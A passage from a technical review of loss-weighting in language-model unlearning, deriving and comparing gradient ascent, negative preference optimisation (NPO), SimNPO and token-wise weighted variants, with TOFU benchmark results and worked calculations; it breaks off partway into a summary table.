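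The average BERTScore was about 0.53 when the runs ended, and since the score can't exceed 1, at least a third of the passages must have been above the filter's threshold of 0.3. Either the model had not yet forgotten these passages by that standard, or some of them had come back after Tang and colleagues dropped them. Jang and colleagues found that groups of passages stayed forgotten while they unlearned later groups, but their method had no retain term that could restore them.

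Checking once per epoch can also be too infrequent for plain gradient ascent. When Tang and colleagues reran Jang's method on 128 passages, the 1.3B model's memorization accuracy (MA) fell from 92.3% to 8.1% in an average of two epochs, and its perplexity on the Pile exceeded 10,000.

In *Machine Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) keep an example in training after the model meets the unlearning criterion on it, but the example then skips part of the computation and adds only a loss with minimal weight to the next update. Training stops when every example has met the criterion. The developer has to choose both the weight and the criterion, and the paper's description of the rule gives no number for either. Chen and colleagues introduced the rule mainly to save time, and report that their complete method took half as long as an earlier unlearning method.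 The complete method had mixed effects on retention. ChatGLM2 answered ordinary questions as fluently as before, but the smaller OPT-1.3B became less fluent, with its score rising from 3.14 to 4.43 on a measure where lower is better.

An average over 32 passages can meet the stopping criterion while one of them is still memorised. Requiring every example to meet the criterion avoids this, but one example that is slow to meet it can then prolong the run for all the others. Giving finished examples a small weight limits the harm from these extra updates but doesn't remove it. At a weight of 0.01, a hundred further updates push a finished example about as far as one update at full weight.

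Both methods can be written in terms of the weights $w_i$ from the general objective, applied to whole examples:

$$w_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{until example } i \text{ meets the criterion,} \\ \varepsilon & \text{afterwards,} \end{cases}$$

with $\varepsilon = 0$ for Tang and colleagues and a small positive number for Chen and colleagues. This is already saturation weighting, which gives less weight to what the model has forgotten, although in a crude form. The weight drops in a single jump at a threshold that someone has to choose. Until then, every token in the example keeps a weight of 1, even one to which the model already gives almost no probability.

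## How negative preference optimisation weights examples

Negative preference optimisation (NPO) also reduces an example's weight as the model forgets it, but the weight falls smoothly instead of dropping at a threshold. The developer only chooses how quickly it falls. Zhang and colleagues derived NPO from direct preference optimisation, a method for training models on human preferences, by removing the term for preferred responses.

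### From preference pairs to a forget loss

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced that method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Its training data consist of prompts with two answers each, one that people preferred ($y_w$) and one that they rejected ($y_l$). The loss compares how far training has moved the probability of each answer away from its value in the reference model:

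$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{p(y_w \mid x;\theta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{p(y_l \mid x;\theta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, and $\beta > 0$ is the inverse temperature. Zhang and colleagues added the factor $1/\beta$, which only rescales the loss. The gradient raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight for each pair that is large while the model ranks the two answers in the wrong order and shrinks once it ranks them correctly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weight, the model responded to summarisation prompts by repeating the word "when" dozens of times, much like the gibberish that gradient ascent produces.

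In unlearning, the forget-set answer can serve as the rejected answer, but there is no preferred one. Zhang and colleagues simply drop the preferred term, which leaves

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(-\beta\log r)\big] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+r^{\beta})\big], \qquad r = \frac{p(y \mid x;\theta)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The ratio $r$ is the probability the current model gives the whole answer, divided by the probability the reference model gives it. Dropping the preferred-answer term is equivalent to assuming a preferred answer whose probability never changes, because the logarithm of that answer's ratio would be zero. The loss starts at $(2/\beta)\log 2$ and approaches zero as $r$ does, so it is bounded below, unlike the gradient ascent loss. The bound comes from the 1 inside the logarithm. Without the 1, the loss would be $2\log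 r$, which is twice the gradient ascent loss plus a constant.

One could instead supply a preferred answer such as "I don't know" and use DPO unchanged. Zhang and colleagues tested this, and the resulting models also tended to say they didn't know the answers to commonsense questions.

### The weight

To find the gradient for a single example, write $s = \log r = \log p(y \mid x;\theta) - \log p_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. The loss becomes $\tfrac{2}{\beta}\log(1+e^{\beta s})$, and its derivative with respect to $s$ is

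$$\frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\beta e^{\beta s}}{1+e^{\beta s}} = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

The reference model doesn't change during unlearning, so $\nabla_\theta s = \nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x;\theta)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[W\,\nabla_\theta \log p(y \mid x;\theta)\big], \qquad W = \frac{2r^{\beta}}{1+r^{\beta}}.$$

The second factor in the expectation is the gradient used in gradient ascent, so NPO is gradient ascent with a weight on each example. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) write NPO in this form in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*. They compute $W$ from the current model and treat it as a constant during differentiation.

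At the start, $r = 1$ and so $W = 1$, which makes the first step identical to a step of gradient ascent. As $r$ falls towards zero, $W$ approaches $2r^{\beta}$ and so also falls towards zero. If training on other data makes the model more confident in a forget-set answer than the reference model was, $W$ rises above 1 but never exceeds 2.

The inverse temperature $\beta$ determines how much forgetting it takes to reduce the weight. $W$ reaches one half when $r^{\beta} = 1/3$, at which point the answer's log-probability has fallen by about $1.1/\beta$ nats (a nat is one unit of natural logarithm). That is 11 nats at $\beta = 0.1$, 2.2 nats at $\beta = 0.5$ and 1.1 nats at $\beta = 1$. As $\beta$ goes to zero, $r^{\beta}$ goes to 1 for any fixed $r$, so $W$ also goes to 1 and NPO reduces to gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove this limit for the gradient and, after subtracting the constant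 $(2/\beta)\log 2$, for the loss.

Under gradient ascent, the push on a forgotten token's logit stays close to 1, but under NPO it becomes $W(1-p)$ and shrinks toward zero. *CUNO* (2026), a paper on unlearning in graph neural networks, states the same contrast as a proposition. It says that the length of the gradient over all the logits tends to 1 under gradient ascent. The limit can actually be anything from 1 to $\sqrt{2}$, depending on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes, but the contrast still holds.

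The smaller push also gives a retain term a better chance. In the worst case considered earlier, where a forgotten and a retained token share a single parameter, the two forces now balance when

$$\lambda\,(1-q) = W(1-p),$$

where $q$ is the retained token's probability. With $\lambda = 1$ and $W = 0.01$, the retained token settles at a $q$ of about 0.99, instead of falling as low as the forgotten one.

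This protection is absent at the start, when every example has weight 1. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured the weights on the 5% TOFU task in *Simplicity Prevails* and found that most were still close to 1 in the first epoch, although they varied widely. Model utility also dropped more in the early epochs than with their own method, SimNPO, which uses no reference model. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues ran the same task, the average weight fell rapidly from 1 to 0.

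### One weight for a whole answer

The ratio $r$ compares the probabilities of entire answers, so small changes in the probabilities of many tokens multiply into a large change in $r$. If every token of a 40-token answer loses 0.5 nats of log-probability, the answer loses 20 nats in total, and $r = e^{-20} \approx 2\times10^{-9}$. The table gives the weight for this answer and for a shorter and a longer answer that lose the same amount per token.

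| Answer length | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.013 |
| 40 tokens | 0.24 | 0.00009 | $4\times10^{-9}$ |
| 100 tokens | 0.013 | $3\times10^{-11}$ | $4\times10^{-22}$ |

A 0.5-nat drop in log-probability takes a token from a probability of 0.99 to 0.60. If every token of the answer is at 0.60, each is still the model's most likely choice, so the model can recite the answer word for word and the answer's extraction strength is still 1. Yet NPO now gives the answer almost none of its original weight at $\beta = 0.5$, and about a quarter of it at $\beta = 0.1$.

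Real losses are unlikely to be spread so evenly. The same 20 nats could come from two tokens that carry the fact, such as "Historical" and "Fiction" in the answer about Carmen Montenegro, if each lost 10 nats and the other 38 tokens didn't change. The model would then have forgotten the fact, but $W$ would be the same as in the even case. A weight computed from the total therefore can't distinguish a forgotten answer from one that the model can still recite. It also multiplies the gradient of every token in the answer, including ordinary phrasing to which a retrained model would assign just as high a probability. Wang, Zhou and colleagues therefore propose a version that computes $W$ separately for each token.

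For the same loss per token, a long answer loses its weight much sooner than a short one. Fan and colleagues found some evidence that NPO forgets long answers more thoroughly, although this weighting would lead one to expect the opposite. When they split the 5% forget set by answer length, NPO's forget quality was 0.58 on the shorter half and 0.81 on the longer half. They explain this by saying that long answers are easier to forget and that NPO optimises for them at the expense of short ones. But the evidence is weak, since each half contains only about 100 questions and both values are far above 0.05.

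The weight is also relative to each answer's starting probability. For example, two 40-token answers might start with per-token probabilities of 0.99 and 0.50. If both lose 0.5 nats of log-probability per token, they get the same weight, even though their per-token probabilities fall to 0.60 and 0.30. Fan and colleagues call this dependence on the starting point "reference model bias".

### How fast the model moves away

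Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO diverges more slowly than gradient ascent in a simple setting. The model is a logistic regression with two classes. There are $n_f$ forget examples, no more than the inputs have dimensions, and the inputs are nearly orthogonal, meaning that the dot product of any two is at most a small constant divided by $n_f$. The optimiser is plain gradient descent on the forget loss alone, with step size $\eta$. Let $D(t)$ be the distance from the initial model after $t$ steps. Up to constants that don't depend on $t$ or $n_f$,

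$$D_{\text{GA}}(t) \approx \frac{\eta\, t}{\sqrt{n_f}}, \qquad D_{\text{NPO}}(t) \approx \sqrt{n_f}\,\log\!\left(1+\frac{\eta\, t}{n_f}\right).$$

Gradient ascent moves away linearly in the number of steps, and NPO only logarithmically.

A simplified calculation, which is not in the paper, shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose that gradient ascent lowers an answer's log-probability by $k$ nats at every step. NPO multiplies this by $W$. If the answer has lost $u$ nats so far, then $r = e^{-u}$, and treating the steps as continuous gives

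$$\frac{du}{dt} = \frac{2k}{1+e^{\beta u}} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad u + \frac{e^{\beta u}-1}{\beta} = 2kt.$$

For large $t$ the exponential dominates, and $u$ grows like $\tfrac{1}{\beta}\log(2\beta k t)$. The bounds in Zhang and colleagues' proof contain the same factor $1/\beta$. With $k = 1$, the total losses in nats are:

| Steps | Gradient ascent | NPO, $\beta = 0.1$ | NPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | NPO, $\beta = 1$ |
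|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 29 | 9.1 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 53 | 13.8 | 7.6 |

NPO slows the divergence but does not stop it. At $\beta = 0.5$, the log-probability still falls during the last 900 steps, by less than 5 nats in total.

The theorem does not involve retained data. Its distance is the norm of $X(\theta_t-\theta_0)$, where the rows of $X$ are the forget inputs, so it measures only how much the model's scores on the forget examples have changed. It does not establish whether slower change in those scores means less damage elsewhere. Near-orthogonality also means that an update on one example hardly affects the others, whereas TOFU's questions about different authors share much of their wording. The TOFU experiments also used AdamW, which partly undoes any shrinkage that affects the whole gradient equally. In those runs, NPO's advantage may come as much from the balance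 between the forget and retain terms as from lower speed.

Experiments on small models support the theorem only in part. Zhang and colleagues found that NPO with a retain loss drifted slowly and then levelled off on the synthetic classification problem where gradient ascent kept drifting even with a retain loss, although NPO's learning rate was ten times higher. *IMU* (2025), which proposes weights based on each example's estimated influence, reports a less favourable result. NPO quickly reduced accuracy on the forget set to about 2.4% and held it there, but utility kept falling, from 92.0% to 85.9%. The paper also includes its own divergence analysis for weighted examples, but explicitly avoids ranking gradient ascent and NPO by speed.

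### The original TOFU experiments

Zhang and colleagues tested NPO on Llama-2-7B-chat with the same settings as their gradient ascent runs, both alone and with either a cross-entropy or a KL retain term. They compared it with methods including gradient ascent with the same retain terms, DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, and ordinary fine-tuning on such refusals. They report $\beta = 0.1$ for DPO but give no value for NPO on TOFU, so it is hard to relate the results to the weights calculated above.

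On the 1% task, the three NPO variants reached near-perfect forget quality, and some other methods also passed the 0.05 threshold. On the 5% task, only NPO variants passed. On the 10% task, no method without NPO passed, and NPO with the cross-entropy term was the only method to pass while largely preserving model utility. These comparisons take each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked. NPO's forget quality rose and then plateaued.

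The answers also looked more like those of a retrained model. Asked about a forgotten author, the model trained with NPO and the retain term gave a fluent but wrong answer in the same format as the original. The NPO loss specifies no replacement answer, so the source of these answers isn't obvious. Wang, Wang and colleagues investigated this on the 5% task with two small Llama-3.2 models. They took the final model's answers and computed whether the NPO gradient at earlier checkpoints, saved every ten steps, would make those answers more likely. It did at every checkpoint. Some agreement is expected, because the updates have to lead from the initial model to the final one, but the result suggests that NPO moves steadily towards its final answers.

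Later results on the 5% task are mixed. Fan and colleagues, several of whom helped invent NPO, obtained a forget quality of 0.79 with NPO and a cross-entropy term, compared with about $10^{-9}$ for gradient ascent. Wang, Zhou and colleagues obtained only about $5\times10^{-5}$ with NPO, a KL term and $\beta = 0.5$. Both groups used a 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, so NPO's success on this task must depend heavily on the settings.

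The utility scores also understate some of the damage. In the runs by Fan and colleagues, NPO lowered model utility only from 0.62 to 0.57, but ROUGE-L recall on the retained fictitious authors fell from 0.98 to 0.47, and the probability of the correct answers fell from 0.99 to 0.51. Model utility is a harmonic mean, and it fell only slightly because recall on real authors and world facts hardly changed and some of the other component scores rose.

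### Why more retention improved forgetting

Zhang and colleagues varied the retain term's weight $\lambda$ from 0 to 5 on the 10% task. Utility rose throughout, as expected. Forget quality also improved until $\lambda$ reached 2 and then began to fall, even though one would expect a stronger retain term to weaken forgetting.

They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence patterns and general language while NPO removes the particular facts. Forget quality is higher for this combination because it measures similarity to a retrained model, which has learned the format of TOFU's answers from the other authors and lacks only the facts. A model that has also lost the format is less similar to the retrained model, however little it retains about the forgotten authors. This reason for the improvement would not apply under a measure of full removal, such as extraction strength.

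The formula for $W$ suggests a plausible explanation for Zhang and colleagues' result, though they did not measure individual tokens and nobody has yet confirmed it. NPO applies the same weight to every token of an answer, but the retain set contains many of the same phrases, so the retain term pushes their probabilities back up. It has no such effect on the name of an author's genre if that name appears only in the forget set. Restoring the shared phrases also raises $W$. In the 40-token example, if the retain term brings 36 tokens back to their original probabilities, the total drop in log-probability shrinks from 20 nats to 2. At $\beta = 0.5$, the weight then rises from 0.00009 to 0.54, and NPO can again lower the probabilities of the other four tokens.

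They suggest that forget quality falls at higher values of $\lambda$ because the NPO term becomes too small relative to the retain term. AdamW makes this more likely because raising one term's share of the gradient then lowers the other's.

The best value of $\lambda$ also depends on how much the model has to forget. With $\lambda = 1$, NPO was the only method whose forget quality passed 0.05 when the forget set was 20% or 30% of TOFU, but this fell to around $10^{-3}$ at 50%. When Zhang and colleagues raised $\lambda$ to 5 for the 50% task and to 12 for a 90% task, forget quality passed 0.05 in both cases, with utility above 0.55.

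The evidence for the 90% result is limited. The paraphrased and wrong answers needed for the truth ratio were publicly available only for the standard 10% forget set, so Zhang and colleagues used questions from that set for all the larger tasks. On the 90% task, they therefore measured forgetting on at most a ninth of what the model was supposed to forget. The retain set for that task contains only 400 question-answer pairs, which TOFU also uses to score utility on retained authors. With $\lambda = 12$, the model trained heavily on the questions later used to test its retention.

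## Other weights that fall with confidence

To compute its weight, NPO takes the probability of the whole answer, divides it by the reference model's probability, and raises the ratio to the power $\beta$. The variants below differ in which of these three steps they change, but they all keep a weight that falls with confidence.

### Weighted gradient ascent

The simplest variant drops the reference model and gives every token its own weight. Wang, Zhou and colleagues call it weighted gradient ascent (WGA). To counter the inverse confidence $1/p$, they multiply each token's gradient by a power of its own probability:

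$$w_i = p(y_i \mid x, y_{<i};\theta)^{\alpha}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$ this is plain gradient ascent, and with $\alpha = 1$ the weight cancels the inverse confidence exactly. At $\alpha = 5$, a value they used on TOFU, the weights are:

| Confidence $p$ | Weight $p^5$ | Push on the logit $p^5(1-p)$ | Push under gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.059 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.031 | 0.016 | 0.5 |
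| 0.1 | 0.00001 | 0.000009 | 0.9 |

Gradient ascent pushes harder on the token at 0.1, but weighted gradient ascent pushes over 6,000 times as hard on the token at 0.9.

If the weight is held constant during differentiation, the rule is equivalent to minimising a simple loss:

$$p^{\alpha}\,\nabla_\theta \log p = p^{\alpha-1}\,\nabla_\theta\, p = \nabla_\theta\!\left(\frac{p^{\alpha}}{\alpha}\right).$$

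The loss $p^{\alpha}/\alpha$ is never negative, and it flattens out as $p$ approaches zero. For $\alpha = 1$ it is just the probability itself.

Holding the weight constant changes the result of training. If the software also differentiates through the weight, it minimises $p^{\alpha}\log p$, whose gradient is $p^{\alpha}(1+\alpha\log p)\,\nabla_\theta\log p$. The weight in this gradient reaches zero at $p = e^{-1/\alpha}$ and is negative below it, so training pushes the probability back up. Yüce and colleagues use this version deliberately, because their theory requires a forget loss with a lower bound, and they use the exponent to set a target probability. In this version, an exponent of 5 gives a target of 0.82, at which the model would still recite the answer, and a target of 0.01 needs an exponent of about 0.22. Wang, Zhou and colleagues report an extraction strength of 0.005 on the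 5% forget set with $\alpha = 5$ and Llama-2-7B, so they almost certainly held the weight constant.

Their advice on $\alpha$ is less clear. In an appendix, they prefer small values because even $\alpha = 0.1$ was enough for the gain in forgetting to outweigh the damage to retained data. They also warn that a very large $\alpha$ can end the unlearning too early, but their tuned TOFU runs used $\alpha$ values of 5 and 7.

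An ablation by Yüce and colleagues suggests how much a falling weight matters. They used labels marking which tokens of each TOFU answer carried the facts, and unlearned only those tokens from Llama-3.2-1B. Their score is the percentage reduction in how much of the forgotten answers a judge model could find, minus the percentage loss on retained answers. With the labels, plain gradient ascent scored 39.5 and the loss $p^{\beta}\log p$ scored 86.2. Weighted gradient ascent without labels scored 41.5. These are single runs, so the gap between 39.5 and 41.5 means little, but the jump to 86.2 is unlikely to be noise.

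### Token-wise NPO

Wang, Zhou and colleagues also apply NPO's weight to one token at a time. Writing $p$ for the token's current probability and $p_{\text{ref}}$ for its probability under the reference model, token-wise NPO (TNPO) uses

$$w_i = \frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

The earlier 40-token answer has lost 20 nats of log-probability, and NPO gives it the same weight however that loss is distributed across its tokens. With token-wise weights and $\beta = 4$, every token has a weight of 0.24 if each has lost 0.5 nats. If instead two factual tokens have lost 10 nats each, their weights are around $10^{-17}$ and the other 38 tokens keep a weight of 1.

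This is more precise, but the 38 tokens may be ordinary phrasing that a retrained model would also predict, and their weights fall only once they too have lost probability. By then, NPO would have stopped lowering the probability of the whole answer. Weighted gradient ascent has the same problem, since its weight stays high wherever the model stays confident.

Token-wise NPO also starts every token at a weight of 1, including tokens the model never learned to predict. A token with a probability of 0.05 before unlearning has little probability to remove, but the first step still applies gradient ascent to it at full weight. Weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 5$ would give it a weight of about $3\times10^{-7}$.

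Multiplying the two weights together gives weighted token-wise NPO (WTNPO):

$$w_i = \frac{2p^{\alpha+\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

Wang, Zhou and colleagues added the factor $p^{\alpha}$ because token-wise NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ began to hurt performance on retained data in the last few of about 60 steps. Such a small $\beta$ keeps token-wise NPO close to gradient ascent. The added factor keeps shrinking as the token's probability $p$ falls, though it also weakens the unlearning. In the benchmark runs they set $\alpha = 1.5$, which would give a token with an initial probability of 0.05 a starting weight of 0.011.

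### Saturation and unlikelihood weights

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Criteria of Loss Reweighting to Enhance LLM Unlearning*, introduced the term saturation for this kind of weighting. They adapted their own saturation weight from work on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data:

$$w_i = \frac{p}{p+\tau}, \qquad \tau > 0.$$

Weighting the gradient ascent loss by $p/(p+\tau)$, with the weight held constant during differentiation, amounts to minimising $\log(p+\tau)$. The constant $\tau$ stops this loss from falling below $\log\tau$. At the default of $\tau = 1$, the weight falls slowly with $p$, from 0.47 at $p = 0.9$ to 0.33 at 0.5 and 0.09 at 0.1. Yang and colleagues also tried a weight of $p^{\beta}$, called SimSat, and note that it has the same form as weighted gradient ascent. When they plotted the weights during training, more of the $p^{\beta}$ weights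 than the $p/(p+\tau)$ weights had approached zero at the same step.

The unlikelihood loss is older than any of these. Researchers first used it to stop text generators from repeating themselves. It minimises $-\log(1-p)$, and a short derivation gives its weight:

$$\nabla_\theta\big[-\log(1-p)\big] = \frac{1}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta\, p = \frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla_\theta \log p.$$

The unlikelihood loss has a weight of 99 at $p = 0.99$, 1 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.11 at $p = 0.1$. The weight has no upper limit, but multiplying it by $1-p$ gives a push of $p$ on the logit, which never exceeds 1. On memorised text, the loss therefore starts at nearly full strength and slows down, unlike gradient ascent, which starts slowly and speeds up.

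It has no setting to tune, and it pushes hard on every token the model predicts well, including ordinary wording. A token with probability 0.99 gets a push of 0.99, compared with 0.0095 under weighted gradient ascent with $\alpha = 5$. The push under weighted gradient ascent is small when $p$ is near 0 or 1 and largest at $p = \alpha/(\alpha+1)$, which is about 0.83 for $\alpha = 5$.

### SimNPO

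Fan and colleagues keep one weight per answer but remove the reference model and correct for length. They borrowed the idea from SimPO, a version of direct preference optimisation without a reference model. For an answer of $n$ tokens, let $\bar p = p(y \mid x;\theta)^{1/n}$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities. The SimNPO loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimNPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(-\frac{\beta}{n}\log p(y \mid x;\theta) - \gamma\right)\right] = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1+e^{\gamma}\bar p^{\,\beta})\big].$$

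The margin $\gamma \ge 0$ delays the fall of the weight until the answer is less probable. In a sweep on the 5% TOFU task, larger margins reduced model utility, and Fan and colleagues set $\gamma = 0$ by default. Each answer's gradient then has the weight

$$w = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{2\,\bar p^{\,\beta}}{1+\bar p^{\,\beta}}.$$

The fraction on the right is NPO's weight with $\bar p$ in place of the ratio $r$. It depends only on the current probability of an average token. If the token probabilities in an answer fall from 0.99 to 0.60, the fraction falls from 0.99 to 0.44 at $\beta = 2.5$, whether the answer has 10 tokens or 100. The factor $1/n$ turns the sum of the token gradients into an average. Since $\bar p$ cannot exceed 1, the whole weight is at most $1/n$.

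### The two charges against NPO

Fan and colleagues argue that the reference model makes NPO divide unlearning unevenly between easy and hard examples. To test this, they split the 5% forget set in half and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on the retain set and one half, which the model memorised. They then unlearned both halves. With NPO, forget quality was 0.00 on the memorised half and 0.47 on the unseen half, and model utility fell from 0.62 to 0.49. With SimNPO, forget quality was 0.70 on both halves and utility was 0.57.

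They explain that the memorised half has a higher probability under the reference model and so gets a smaller weight. This cannot be true at the start, when the ratio $r$ is 1 for every answer. The imbalance comes later, because the weight depends only on how far an answer's log-probability has fallen. A model that has never seen a TOFU answer gives its tokens a typical probability of about 0.15. Suppose a memorised and an unseen answer, both of 40 tokens, lose the same log-probability at $\beta = 0.1$. When both weights have dropped to 0.12, the memorised tokens have a probability of 0.5 and the unseen ones 0.08. SimNPO gives the two answers different weights from the first step, 0.99 for the memorised answer and 0.017 for the unseen one before the division by length.

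The case about answer length is weaker. Fan and colleagues approximate how an answer's average token probability falls under NPO. If the probability starts near 1, their formula gives the time to halve it as

$$t \propto \frac{2^{\beta n}-1}{2\beta n^2}.$$

They conclude that NPO forgets long answers faster than short ones, but this holds only while $\beta n$ is small. At $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives a forgetting time of 0.050 for 10 tokens, 0.038 for 20, 0.047 for 40 and 0.51 for 100. A longer answer has more token gradients lowering its probability, but its weight also falls sooner, and beyond about 23 tokens this makes longer answers slower to forget. Under SimNPO, the time does not depend on length.

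They also criticise NPO for having no smoothing at the start, when every weight is 1. SimNPO has almost as little on memorised text, where the fraction in its weight starts at about 0.99. At the start, the two methods' weights differ mainly by the factor $1/n$. SimNPO's weights favoured short answers during the first two epochs and became more even afterwards.

That factor also changes the balance with the retain term. Yang and colleagues report a recommended retain weight of $\lambda = 0.1375$ for SimNPO, while Fan and colleagues searched values between 0.5 and 1.5 for NPO. For a 40-token answer, SimNPO's forget term therefore starts about one-fifth as strong, relative to the retain term, as NPO's with $\lambda = 1$. Some of the utility SimNPO preserves in the early epochs may come from this balance and have little to do with the reference model.

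One of Fan and colleagues' own tests supports the same conclusion. As $\beta$ goes to zero, SimNPO becomes gradient ascent with each answer's loss divided by its length, and its weight no longer falls with confidence. With a retain term, this version still reached much better forget quality than gradient ascent with a retain term but no division by length. The main comparison between NPO and SimNPO combines two separate changes, removing the reference model and dividing by length.

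### The Markov-chain experiments

Fan and colleagues also compared the methods on synthetic data, where they could control length and memorisation. They generated sequences from ten-state Markov chains, in which the next state depends only on the current one. Retain sequences moved mostly among states 1 to 3. One forget group moved among states 4 to 6 and the other among states 7 to 9, with a 20% chance of leaking to other states. They trained a four-layer GPT-2 model on 80% of 10,000 retain sequences and 5,000 from each forget group, then ran 50 unlearning steps on forget data alone. They measured both forgetting and damage using the KL divergence between the model's predictions and the true transition probabilities.

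In the length experiment, sequences in the second forget group had 5 states and all other sequences had 20. When both methods had forgotten the short group as thoroughly as a retrained model, NPO had damaged the model's predictions on retain sequences more than SimNPO had. In the memorisation experiment, all sequences had 20 states, but the model had not seen the second forget group before unlearning. At the same level of damage, NPO left a larger gap between the two forget groups than SimNPO did.

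These runs had no retain term, so SimNPO's advantage here does not depend on its value of $\lambda$. They support both parts of the first criticism, at least in a small model with cleanly separated data. The groups use different states, whereas TOFU's forget and retain answers share much of their wording.

### Sharper weights and coarser weights

All these methods have a setting that controls how sharply the weight falls. Yang and colleagues varied this setting, $\beta$, for the weight $p^{\beta}$ on TOFU and measured extraction strength. As $\beta$ rose, the model retained more and forgot less.

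The simplified calculation used earlier for NPO shows roughly how large this effect is. It assumes that unweighted ascent lowers a token's log-probability by 1 nat per step, starting from a probability near 1. With the weight $p^{\alpha}$, the log-probability falls by $\tfrac{1}{\alpha}\log(1+\alpha t)$ nats after $t$ steps. After 100 steps, the token's probability is about 0.01 for $\alpha = 1$, 0.07 for $\alpha = 2$ and 0.29 for $\alpha = 5$. Another 900 steps at $\alpha = 5$ lower it only to 0.18. A larger $\alpha$ therefore leaves tokens at a higher probability after any practical number of steps, which protects retained data but also leaves more of the forget set in place.

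Yang and colleagues then tested whether the weight needs to be smooth. They ranked the tokens of each answer by probability, gave a chosen fraction a weight of 1, and gave the rest 0. This did better than plain gradient ascent with a retain term, but not as well as smooth weights. Unlike the rules that drop forgotten examples, this scheme keeps the total weight constant during training because the fraction is fixed.

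They also tested how finely to apply the weights, using four levels:

- **Token:** each token has its own weight.
- **Group:** they rank an answer's tokens by weight, divide them into groups, and give each group its average.
- **Instance:** the whole answer has one weight.
- **Batch:** all the answers in a batch share the average of their instance weights.

Retention improved with $\beta$ at every level, but the model forgot much less at the instance and batch levels. The finer levels gave the better trade-off overall.

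Coarseness may not be the only reason. If the instance weight is the probability of the whole answer raised to the power $\beta$, as the general formula suggests, the same $\beta$ makes the weight fall far more steeply at the instance level than at the token level. For a 40-token answer in which each token has probability 0.9, with $\beta = 1$, each token-level weight is 0.9 and the instance weight is about 0.015. A fair comparison would divide the exponent by the answer's length, as SimNPO does.

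The ranking also depends on the retain term. When Yang and colleagues removed it, token-wise weights caused severe over-forgetting on the 5% and 10% tasks, with extraction strength on retain data close to zero. Instance weights reduced the problem slightly. This fits the concern about ordinary phrasing, because a token-wise weight keeps lowering the probability of common words for as long as the model predicts them, and without a retain term nothing raises it again.

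### Variants since late 2025

*UnlearningSoup* (2026) still lists NPO and weighted gradient ascent among existing methods, and *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) uses NPO as a baseline. Several recent methods change how the unlearning update shrinks as the model's confidence falls. *CALIBURN* (2026) derives a token weight from the model's current confidence, and this weight is bounded when its exponent $\beta$ is at least 1. When $\beta$ is below 1, the exponent does not guarantee a limit on the size of an update.

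Other methods replace the log-probability itself. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) introduces JensUn, which uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two distributions.

*BLADE* (2026) raises the entropy of the model's prediction for each token, which measures uncertainty over the whole vocabulary, until the entropy reaches a chosen fraction of its maximum. The gradient for that token is then exactly zero, whereas the weights described so far only approach zero as the probability does. Entropy also doesn't depend on which token is correct, so the loss still makes a model less certain when it has become confident in a wrong answer.

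Two objections apply to most of this family. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) argues that weighted gradient ascent and token-wise NPO weight tokens only by confidence, ignoring which ones carry the meaning. Yin and colleagues argue that unlearning stays incomplete because the forget loss's gradient on a forgotten token fades, and the retain term then holds the token above the retrained model's level. They again used the log-probability gap between the correct token and its strongest rival, at the position in each answer where the model was least certain. Across 14 methods and three sizes of Llama-3, this gap ended above the retrained model's in 41 of 42 cases, and fine-tuning on twenty forget examples brought back much of the forgotten material.

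A vanishing weight can't be the whole explanation, because several of the 14 methods don't have one and stopped in the same range. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this and treat saturation as one possible cause. Their remedy adds a term whose weight depends on the distance from the retrained model's gap:

$$w = \sigma\big(\kappa\,(m - m_{\text{ret}})\big),$$

where $m$ is the current model's gap, $m_{\text{ret}}$ is the retrained model's, and $\kappa$ sets the sharpness. The weight is near 1 while the gap is well above the target, one half at the target, and smaller below it. After this treatment the models resisted relearning better but lost some performance on retained data. On the 10% task with the smallest model, the gap ended on average 30.8 nats below the retrained model's. That may suit full removal, but it is a large overshoot if the goal is to match retraining.

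The table sets out the main weights, with $p_0$ for a token's probability before unlearning. The settings look less different once converted to a per-token scale. NPO with $\beta = 0.1$ on a 40-token answer reacts to an even loss like a token-wise exponent of 4, which is close to the values researchers chose for the other methods. (The $\beta = 0.5$ that Wang, Zhou and colleagues used for NPO corresponds to 20.)

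| Method | Weight on the gradient of $\log p$ | Starting value | As confidence goes to zero | Setting to tune, with values used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$, whole answer | 1 | falls to 0 like $2r^{\beta}$ | $\beta$: 0.05 to 0.5 |
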